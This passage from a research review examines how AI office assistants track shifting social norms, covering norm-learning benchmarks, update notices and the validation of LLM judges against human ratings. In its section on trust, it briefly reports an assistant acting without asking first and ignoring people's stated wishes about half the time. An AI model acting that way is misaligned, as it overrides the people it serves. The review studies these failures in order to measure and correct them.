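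*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) studied adaptation in an assistant that makes unprompted suggestions. Each of the 34 participants read ten everyday situations and gave feedback after each one. The assistant either adjusted to their feedback, ignored it, or adjusted only every other time. Trust was highest for the assistant that always adjusted and lowest for the one that never did, with the mixed version generally in between. Several people noticed that their ratings had no effect on the unchanging assistant. The researchers treat these differences as descriptive because each version had only about 11 participants.

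### Telling people about an update

An assistant that adapts without telling people may not regain their trust, because those who have stopped using it won't see the change. For example, an employee who no longer enters medical appointments in the calendar won't find out that the assistant has stopped announcing them. A notice could tell people that the assistant now behaves differently, but it should also help them judge whether they want the change, because the fake update message described earlier raised trust even though nothing had improved.

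*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested several ways to announce a change to an AI agent. The 280 participants corrected the moves of an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava in a simple game. After each of five rounds, the system used the corrections to choose a new version of the agent. One group read only that the agent had been updated, and the new version took over automatically. It was better overall in just 65% of cases in that group. The other groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose between them.

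The situation shown in the demonstration made a large difference. When an update had made the agent worse overall, participants who saw both versions in the situation where the versions' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Participants who saw them in the situation they had just corrected did so only 42.0% of the time, which is below chance. They had watched the agent fix the mistake they pointed out, but could not see what else had changed. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so asking people whether they like an update notice is a poor way to test it.

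The better demonstration also led more people to let the agent play a final round for them, with a bonus that depended on the score, but Solomon and colleagues found only a marginal difference from the group that read a plain notice. The clearer benefit was that, among people who saw the better demonstration, those who handed over control had better agents than those who didn't. This was not true of the other groups.

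For the office, this suggests a notice that shows the assistant's old and new replies to a question about a medical appointment. Replies about a free meeting room would not show the change, because they would be the same before and after. In the experiment, the game's score showed which version was better. The office has no such score, so the researcher would need new acceptability ratings to find out.

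### How language models pick up a norm

All of this assumes that the assistant can work out what the new norm is. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents can do so from experience. An agent enters a simulated place, such as a café, where everyone is subject to a hidden rule about, for example, which door to leave by or what shape the queue should take. The researchers made up 50 such rules so that no model could have learned them in training. When anyone breaks the rule, a red X appears on them that everyone can see. After 200 steps, the agent has to complete tasks in the same place without breaking the rule.

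The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed the task without a violation 55.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 44.0% of the time. Its rate rose to 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so discovering the norm was much harder for this model than following it.

The agents learned most from their own violations. Their beliefs about the rule improved less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief while other agents made 173 unpenalized moves that contradicted it, and gave it up only after a penalty of its own. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied either on watching others or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

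If an office assistant learned in the same way, it would have to offend people before it could adapt. Even if colleagues had all stopped mentioning each other's appointments, the assistant would take little notice until somebody complained to it directly. Each complaint would mean another violation and a further loss of trust. This is an inference, because the rules in NormGym never changed during a run. But the stronger models' beliefs improved mainly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the agents kept breaking the rule, so an established belief may be hard to shift. Li and colleagues used training to raise a small model's success rate on unfamiliar rules from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

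Results from another benchmark are somewhat more favourable. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) placed six models in simulated group chats with unstated norms, such as answering bad news with dark humour instead of sympathy. The more often Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had seen others follow the norm before first breaking it, the less often they broke it afterwards. The correlations were modest, at −0.33 and −0.24, and the four open-weight models showed no such pattern. Chat norms may be easier for models to pick up than an arbitrary rule about doors because they resemble things the models have read about.

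Jacniacki and Bilski also found that models backed down after 80.4% of direct rebukes but only 61.4% of mocking imitations. The models complied more often with norms that suited their usual style, at 99.3% for informal address and 64.3% for formal. An assistant may therefore adapt quickly when a norm shifts towards its default behaviour and slowly when it shifts away, particularly in an office where people express disapproval through jokes.

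The simplest way to shorten the delay is to tell the assistant about the new norm. Someone has to notice the change first, which is a reason to repeat the acceptability survey regularly instead of leaving the assistant to learn from complaints.

### The missing experiment

A proper test would use eight groups to vary three things independently: whether the norm shifts, whether the system adapts, and whether people receive a repair message. In the office version, participants would work with the assistant for two weeks. Halfway through, those in the norm-shift groups would learn that most of their colleagues now object to hearing why someone is away. In half of the eight groups, the assistant would then stop giving reasons and give only times.

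The invented figures below show why all the combinations are necessary. They are average trust ratings at the end, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the four groups that received no repair message.

| | The assistant still names the appointment | The assistant gives only times |
|---|---|---|
| The norm stays the same | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| The norm becomes stricter | 3.9 | 4.8 |

The norm shift alone lowers an unchanged assistant's score by 1.3 points. After the shift, an assistant that adapts scores 0.9 points higher than one that doesn't. But where the norm hasn't changed, the same adaptation lowers the score by 0.3 points, because people miss the extra detail. The benefit of keeping up with the norm is therefore 0.9 + 0.3, or 1.2 points. A researcher who tested adaptation only after a shift couldn't have separated this benefit from people's general liking for detail.

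The repair message has to be true in every group, so it can't be an apology for a malfunction. It could instead explain the assistant's rule for what it says about absent people and when somebody last changed that rule. Using this message in the group where nothing has changed would also show whether it affects trust when there is nothing to repair.

The researcher should first check that the norm really shifted. The experiment would be more informative with a ninth group, in which the norm against naming appointments applies from the start and the assistant begins breaking it halfway through. By the end, the assistant's behaviour and the norm would be the same as in the group where the norm changed and the assistant didn't. The DeepMind formula predicts equal trust in both groups, since it depends only on the current gap between behaviour and norm. People might be harsher on the assistant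 that changed, especially if they see the change as a choice, as with the violations that Kox and colleagues studied.

One reason such an experiment is missing may be the number of participants it needs. If trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, detecting a 0.5-point benefit from keeping up with the norm, with 80% power, takes about 1,130 people across the eight groups. Detecting a 0.5-point change in that benefit due to the repair message takes four times as many. Measuring each person's trust beforehand would reduce these numbers, but having participants work in teams would raise them because teammates influence one another.

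### Whether a system should follow every shift

Some norms change for the worse, so a system that lags behind is not always a problem to fix. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their model treats E as the right direction by definition and cannot distinguish beneficial changes from harmful ones, such as the erosion of human rights protections. They add that an assistant anchored to older preferences might protect people when the change is harmful. Their proposed remedy weakens the assistant's influence and speeds up its learning whenever the user falls behind E, so it would help people in an increasingly cruel society become crueller too.

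A second reason for caution is that apparent shifts are often noise, as the repeated ratings of moral dilemmas showed. An assistant with a higher learning rate, λ, follows more of this noise. If a user's expressed values fluctuate randomly around a fixed point, the assistant's model picks up λ/(2 − λ) of the variance, which is about 5% at a learning rate of 0.1 and 18% at 0.3. The faster assistant in the worked case recovered in 5 steps instead of 14, but it would also pass on more than three times as much noise, and people may find it hard to trust an assistant that keeps changing its rules.

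However, an assistant that stands still can affect the norm itself. In one extension of the DeepMind model, E depends partly on what people value, as norms do, so assistants that hold their users back also hold back the norm. If institutions respond to people's values as fast as people learn from experience, then with the default settings norms change at a third of the speed that outside pressures alone would produce, compared with half if the assistants had no influence. An assistant built to resist bad changes would also slow good ones, unless somebody specified which were which.

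Developers can specify this by giving an assistant some fixed principles, and another extension of the model shows how doing so might lower trust. In it, the assistant's model of the user settles between the user's values and the developer's. If both have equal influence, and the developer's principles match the values that Sam has abandoned, the distance in the worked case never falls below 0.5 and use never rises above 0.61. That may be acceptable for a principle worth defending, and the lower trust would not be evidence that the assistant was behaving badly.

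The objection is therefore strongest where following the majority would harm someone, and weak where a new norm only requires more restraint. If the office comes to prefer that the assistant give only the times of appointments, people lose a little convenience when it adapts quickly. If 39 of the office's 40 people came to think that the assistant may announce psychiatric appointments, Maria could still be the one who objects. The assistant could keep her appointments private until she agreed to the change, even if the other 39 trusted it less.

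## Comparing automated scores with human ratings

An AI office assistant may answer thousands of questions a month, and researchers cannot ask 40 colleagues to rate every answer. An automated score estimates how well behaviour fits a norm without new human raters. Language models can now predict quite accurately which everyday behaviours Americans find more appropriate than others. They are much worse at predicting how groups differ and how norms have changed, and these predictions matter more to an office with its own norms.

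### Four kinds of score

The simplest automated score compares behaviour with a fixed answer key. For *NormWorlds-CF* (2026), a set of reasoning problems about rules, researchers invented small worlds with explicit facts, rules and priorities, and a program worked out the correct answers. They did not use a language model to mark the answers, because its biases about norms would have affected the marks. An office's key might include the rule that the assistant must never mention an entry marked private. Checking answers against the key is consistent and takes little effort, but the key covers only written rules and cannot show that the office has stopped accepting one of them.

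A trained classifier labels new examples based on ones that people have labelled, so it can be no better than those labels. Social Chemistry 101, a dataset that could train such a classifier, contains 292,000 rules of thumb about social and moral behaviour. According to *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025), most of the rules had only one annotator, and all the annotators lived in the United States and worked between November 2019 and May 2020. A classifier trained on these labels could treat one person's opinion as a norm, and the labels would not reflect later changes in norms.

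A researcher can also ask a general-purpose language model to predict the average rating a particular group would give. This needs no labelled examples, and the prediction is easy to check because a survey measures the same quantity.

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades what an AI system did. *LoSoNA* (2026) tests whether models adapt to the unwritten norms of a group chat. Its judge receives the norm, with examples of messages that follow or break it, and decides whether a new message complies. A judge could check thousands of the office assistant's answers this way, but it will apply an outdated norm if someone gives it one.

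### Measuring the match

Suppose two models predict how people in the office would rate five possible answers to Sam's question about Maria. The figures are invented and use the scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

| The assistant's answer | Office average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is away | 5.8 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| She is away until three | 6.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| She is at an appointment until three | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
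| She is at a medical appointment | 3.4 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| The name of the clinic | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| **Correlation with the office** | | **1.00** | **0.95** |
| **Mean absolute error** | | **1.20** | **0.38** |

Correlation measures whether a model's predictions rise and fall with the human averages. Researchers often report its square, R², as the share of the variation that the model explains. Model A has a perfect correlation although all its predictions are 1.2 points too low. The mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and rating. Model B is much better by this measure, but it puts the medical appointment on the wrong side of neutral, which is the mistake the office would care about most. If the score will decide which answers the assistant may give, the researcher should also convert both sets of ratings into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" and calculate a chance-corrected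 statistic such as kappa.

Accuracy is a poor measure for ordered answers because, as Galarnyk and colleagues point out, it treats A and E as equally wrong when the correct answer is B. They asked 11 models what share of people would agree with each of 400 rules from Social Chemistry 101, then counted how many steps each answer was from the most common of 50 human ratings. Prompt wording made a large difference. On rules drawn from online confessions, the small model Llama 3.1 8B was off by an average of 0.77 steps with a plain prompt and 2.56 steps when the prompt also described the answer options.

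Averages of human ratings contain errors, so even a perfect model would not match them exactly. If the reliability of the averages is R, the highest correlation a model can be expected to reach is √R, which researchers call the noise ceiling. They can estimate R by splitting the raters in half, correlating the two halves' averages, and applying the Spearman-Brown formula to get the reliability of the whole group. With the reliabilities from the survey of 100 uses of AI, the ceiling is 0.92 for the average of 10 people and 0.61 for a single rater.

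The same reasoning explains why a model can seem to agree with people better than they agree with each other. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) found this with an LLM judge that graded how helpful and how technical chatbot answers were. The researchers think this probably happened because they compared the judge with the average of three people's scores, which reduces individual noise, but compared the people with each other in pairs. With a single-rater reliability of 0.37, two people's ratings correlate at about 0.37, while a perfect model would correlate with the average of three people at about 0.80. A model at 0.60 would therefore exceed the human figure but still be well short of 0.80.

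### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used the 2023 US survey from the fifty-year comparison of norms. The survey had 555 scenarios, made by combining 37 behaviours with 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview. Its 555 participants each rated 50 scenarios, which would give an average of 50 ratings per scenario, but the paper reports about 40, so some ratings may be missing. *Communications AI & Computing* published a version of the study in 2026 as *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*.

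In May 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4.5 five times per scenario what average rating people in the United States would give, and averaged its answers. The R² between these predictions and the average human ratings was 0.89. In August they repeated the test with three newer models, whose R² ranged from 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.91 for GPT-5. The next table shows each model's average error and the share of participants whose ratings were further from the human average than the model's predictions were.

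| Model | Mean absolute error (0–9 scale) | Participants with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

GPT-5 had a higher correlation with the human ratings than GPT-4.5, so it ranked the scenarios better, but its scores were further from the human averages. Sampling noise accounts for only part of these errors. The typical human average had a standard error of 0.32, so a perfect model would still have missed by about 0.26.

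Some mistakes were large. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.73 for reading in church, but people rated it 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people were thinking of hymns and prayers, whereas the models treated reading as a private activity that might disturb the service. All four models underestimated how acceptable people found mumbling at the movies, perhaps because "mumble" usually sounds negative, even though it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema.

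The models also tended to make the same mistakes. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.49. Roughly 0.1 of that 0.49 comes from comparing every model with the same noisy human averages. Shared errors limit the benefit of combining models. If four equally accurate models made unrelated errors, averaging their predictions would halve the typical error. With a correlation of 0.49, the error would fall by only about a fifth.

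### Whether the models beat individual people

Strimling and colleagues conclude that the models predict the norm more accurately than almost any individual. However, the participants rated how appropriate each behaviour was and weren't trying to predict the norm, while the models estimated the average rating. Someone who dislikes the assistant's answer but knows that everyone else approves of it would honestly give it a low rating, and that rating would count as an error in the comparison.

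The researchers acknowledge the difference but defend the comparison, arguing that people rating appropriateness are largely reporting what they think society accepts. The study of AI drivers offers some support for this, since people's stated opinions seemed to include what they believed society wanted. But if raters were only reporting a shared norm, their disagreements would be mistakes, and repeated ratings suggest that many are lasting differences of opinion.

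Averages also tend to be more accurate than individual ratings. The standard error of 0.32 implies that ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about 2.0. If errors follow a normal distribution, the average of six or seven randomly chosen participants would have been about as accurate as GPT-4.5, and the average of about four as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4. This comparison is a more useful description of the models' performance for an office. A prediction as accurate as the average of six or seven raters is good value when it costs almost nothing, but it can't replace a survey of 40 people.

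A fair test would ask people to predict the average rating too, ideally with a bonus for accuracy, as in Krupka and Weber's method. Their predictions might be much closer to the average than their own ratings are. They would still make some errors, because pluralistic ignorance can leave a whole group wrong about what most of its members think.

### Ninety societies

An office needs to know how its norms differ from those of other groups, but the closest large test concerns whole societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' predictions with the survey of everyday norms in 90 societies. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted the average rating of 150 scenarios in each society.

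| Model | Correlation within a society | Correlation between societies | Predicted variation between societies, as a share of the real variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% |

The first column compares different scenarios in the same society, and the second compares the same scenario in different societies. A model that gave every society the same sensible ratings could still do well on the first comparison. The models we tested did somewhat better than that, but their ratings differed far too little between societies, and they often failed to identify which societies were stricter.

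Noise in the survey explains little of this failure. The highest correlation between societies that the survey data allowed averaged 0.90, so about a fifth of the measured variation was sampling noise. After Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this noise and for inconsistency in the models' answers, the correlations rose only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

Accuracy varied with the behaviour. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. People may write more about cultural differences in behaviour they consider vulgar, which would give the models more to learn from. If so, the models will probably predict poorly how cultures differ on what an assistant may say about a colleague's calendar, at least until people write more about it.

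Prompting the models in local languages raised the correlations by only 0.04 to 0.12. When Eriksson and colleagues did not name a society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their predictions for the United States, and the fourth gave ratings closest to its predictions for Australia. A researcher who leaves out the group's name may therefore get a model's estimate of American norms. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compares models' estimates with survey data from 48 nations and likewise reports that the models estimated moral norms more accurately for Western societies than for others.

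Students made up 70% of the survey's respondents on average, which is a weakness of the benchmark. However, asking GPT-5 specifically about university students hardly improved its correlation with the students' ratings, so the high share of students does not seem to explain the poor results.

The models' advantage over individual respondents was also much smaller here. Claude Opus 4.6 was closer to the average than 82% of a society's respondents, but the other three models were closer than only 46% to 58%. For GPT-5.4, the figure was as low as 2% in some societies.

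Some evidence suggests similar differences within a country. In the study by Galarnyk and colleagues, nine of the 11 models matched people aged 18 to 29 more closely than any other age group. The pattern is tentative because those models are now old and, with only 100 annotators, some age groups must have been small. An office whose staff are mostly over 50 should still check a model's predictions against its own ratings.

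### Changes over time

Eriksson and colleagues also tested whether models could reconstruct changes in norms over twenty years. The models estimated ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, and the researchers compared the difference with the change between the two surveys of everyday norms. They repeated the analysis without the ten scenarios about headphones, because the growing acceptance of headphones was already well known.

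| Model | Correlation with real change | Direction correct | Correlation without headphones | Direction correct without headphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.24 | 52% | −0.08 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 46% | −0.09 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23 | 50% | 0.01 | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 65% | 0.35 | 62% |
| Predicting "more permissive" every time | – | 56% | – | 51% |

GPT-5's correlation of 0.24 came entirely from the headphones scenarios, which involve a well-documented change. On the other scenarios, it did no better than chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better even when the headphones scenarios were excluded, but it greatly underestimated the size of the changes. Its estimate rose by only 0.23 points for each additional point of real change, or 0.08 points without the headphones scenarios.

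Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, studied broader values, such as the importance of religion and tolerance of homosexuality. They compared 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023 using the World Values Survey, which repeats the same questions in each round. They combined each country's answers from each round into two scores and used these to place the country on a map. Four models then predicted the answers, and the researchers placed those predictions on the same map.

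When Daryani and colleagues named only the country, the models came fairly close to its latest surveyed position. They missed by 0.15 to 0.24 units on a map where the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. The models were worse at movement. In the ten countries that had moved clearly in one direction, this is the median share of the movement they captured:

| Model | Share of movement captured |
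|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 68% |

Most countries moved towards more secular values and more self-expression, so a model could score well by moving every country that way. Qwen could therefore have the highest share without understanding the changes best. To test for this, Daryani and colleagues checked whether each model's movements matched the real changes in the same years better than those in other years. Qwen's movements did not, and Gemini was the only model that passed every version of the test.

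The models also missed most reversals. Six countries had turned back sharply, and the four models reproduced at least half of the real reversal in only 4 of 24 cases. They exaggerated movement in the four countries that had hardly changed. When the prompt named no year, their answers best matched a survey that was, on average, 4.5 to 7.0 years older than the latest one, although the long gaps between surveys make this lag imprecise.

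Neither study tested newer models such as GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5, which may do better. But both studies tested changes that people had years to write about, whereas the office's norm may have changed last month without leaving any trace in the model's training data. Even a model with perfect knowledge of the past could miss such a recent change, so a model's prediction that nothing has changed is very weak evidence.

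### Checking an LLM judge

How well LLM judges agree with people depends on what they have to decide. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), an LLM judge and a human annotator read 720 responses and decided whether each favoured a candidate from a privileged group, one from a marginalised group, or neither, which is mostly a question about what the response says. The annotator did not see the judge's labels, and the two agreed on 98.8% of the responses (kappa = 0.978).

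Agreement was lower in *The Culture Within* (2026), where three human annotators and two automated judges decided whether responses followed a documented cultural norm. Each judge agreed with about 86% of the human labels, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.73. The judge was stricter in about 86% of the disagreements. The annotators marked 59% of the responses as following the norm, while the judges marked about 49%. If a company used people to assess its old assistant and a judge like these to assess its new one, the new assistant could score about ten percentage points lower even if it followed the norms equally often.

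Using the same judge for both assistants avoids that problem only if the judge is equally strict with both. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) tested for such favouritism. Its judge scored work produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did, and work produced with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference between these gaps was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), but it is the kind of difference to check for.

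Agreement between several automated judges can't replace a comparison with people, because judges can share a mistake, as the models did about mumbling at the movies. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, argue that it sometimes must, because people agree too little about subjective matters such as emotional support. They put human agreement at about 0.45, compared with 0.47 to 0.63 for individual judges and 0.84 for a group of five. Most of the group's advantage comes from averaging, since the Spearman-Brown formula gives five people a reliability of 0.80 if 0.45 is the correlation between two people. The judges' scores also correlated at only about 0.40 with human ratings of real support conversations.

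The comparison with people is informative only if the raters have not seen the judge's score. People tend to stay close to a number or answer they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect with 410 annotators. Groups of five labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, such as why people did or didn't get vaccinated. Some annotators worked without AI suggestions, while others first saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

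The models' suggestions made people more confident but not faster, and people followed them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. When Schroeder and colleagues then used those labels to grade the same models, the models' measured performance rose significantly.

This makes some validation results hard to interpret. To check the judge in NormGym, Li and colleagues showed 31 people its score and reasons, and asked how strongly they agreed. People generally agreed, but they might have given quite different scores if they hadn't seen the judge's first. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that earlier scores can influence a judge's new ones too, so a researcher should also hide last month's scores from the judge.

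### What the scores miss about trust

An automated score can measure behaviour accurately and still be a poor measure of trust. In Oh and colleagues' study of proactive assistants, people's trust fell sharply even though a correctness score would have stayed perfect.

Asking an LLM judge directly about trust may not solve the problem. In a separate test, Oh and colleagues ran nine models as assistants for simulated users, in 23 combinations of model and supporting software. Two LLM judges rated how much each user would trust the assistant, and their ratings correlated at 0.70 with how capably the assistant did its tasks. Claude Opus 5 matched the user's preference about when to ask first only 52.4% of the time, yet the judges gave it 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for technical competence.

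Those two ratings aren't necessarily wrong, because an assistant that acts without permission can still be competent and easy to understand. The judges and the human participants also assessed different records, so the study doesn't directly compare their ratings. Still, a manager who saw only the judges' high scores would have little reason to suspect that the assistant was ignoring people's wishes about half the time.

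The office could add a score for whether the assistant followed each person's stated wishes, which a judge can check from the records. The score would detect some violations early, but it wouldn't show whether people had forgiven the violations or had stopped entering medical appointments in the calendar.

### A combined procedure

Automated scores and human ratings are most useful together. The office could proceed as follows:

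1. **Collect human ratings first.** Staff rate a varied set of the assistant's answers, and the researcher writes down the norm that the ratings imply.
2. **Score every answer automatically.** An answer key checks explicit rules, such as the one about private entries, and an LLM judge applies the written norm to the rest.
3. **Have people rate a random sample each month.** They must not see the judge's scores. The sample should include answers that the judge passed, because checking only the ones it flagged would never reveal what it missed.
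4. **Correct the automated result.** The researcher adds the average difference between people and judge in the sample to the judge's overall figure.
5. **Measure trust separately.** The researcher uses a short questionnaire and a record of what people do.
6. **Collect a full set of ratings again when the norm may have moved.** Reasons include a growing gap between people and judge, several complaints about similar answers, high staff turnover, a new company policy or a leak of personal data.

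Suppose the automated judge labels 10% of 2,000 answers unacceptable. In a random sample of 200, people reject 28 answers (14%) and the judge rejects 18 (9%); both reject 16 of the same answers. The judge's rate in the sample is 5 percentage points too low, so adding 5 points to its overall rate of 10% gives a corrected estimate of 15% for all 2,000 answers. The standard error of this estimate is about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the human sample alone. Without the judge, people would have to rate more than 350 answers to get the same precision.

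The correction also helps detect a norm shift. If people reject 25% of the answers in a later sample and the judge still rejects 9%, the gap has grown from 5 points to 16. The judge is probably applying a norm the office has abandoned. Changing the correction to 16 points would fix the overall estimate, but the judge would still pass the wrong answers, so the researcher needs new ratings and a new written norm.

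The researcher should use the same version of the judge between full surveys, since a software update can change its scores even if neither the assistant nor the norm has changed. If an update is unavoidable, the researcher should score the same old answers with both versions to measure the difference.

Repeating the full survey on a fixed schedule is a useful backup because the warning signs can fail. People who assume that nobody else minds may not complain, and a small monthly sample may miss a gradual change. The office could repeat the survey once a year, even if the judge and the sample still agree, and include some of the original answers unchanged.
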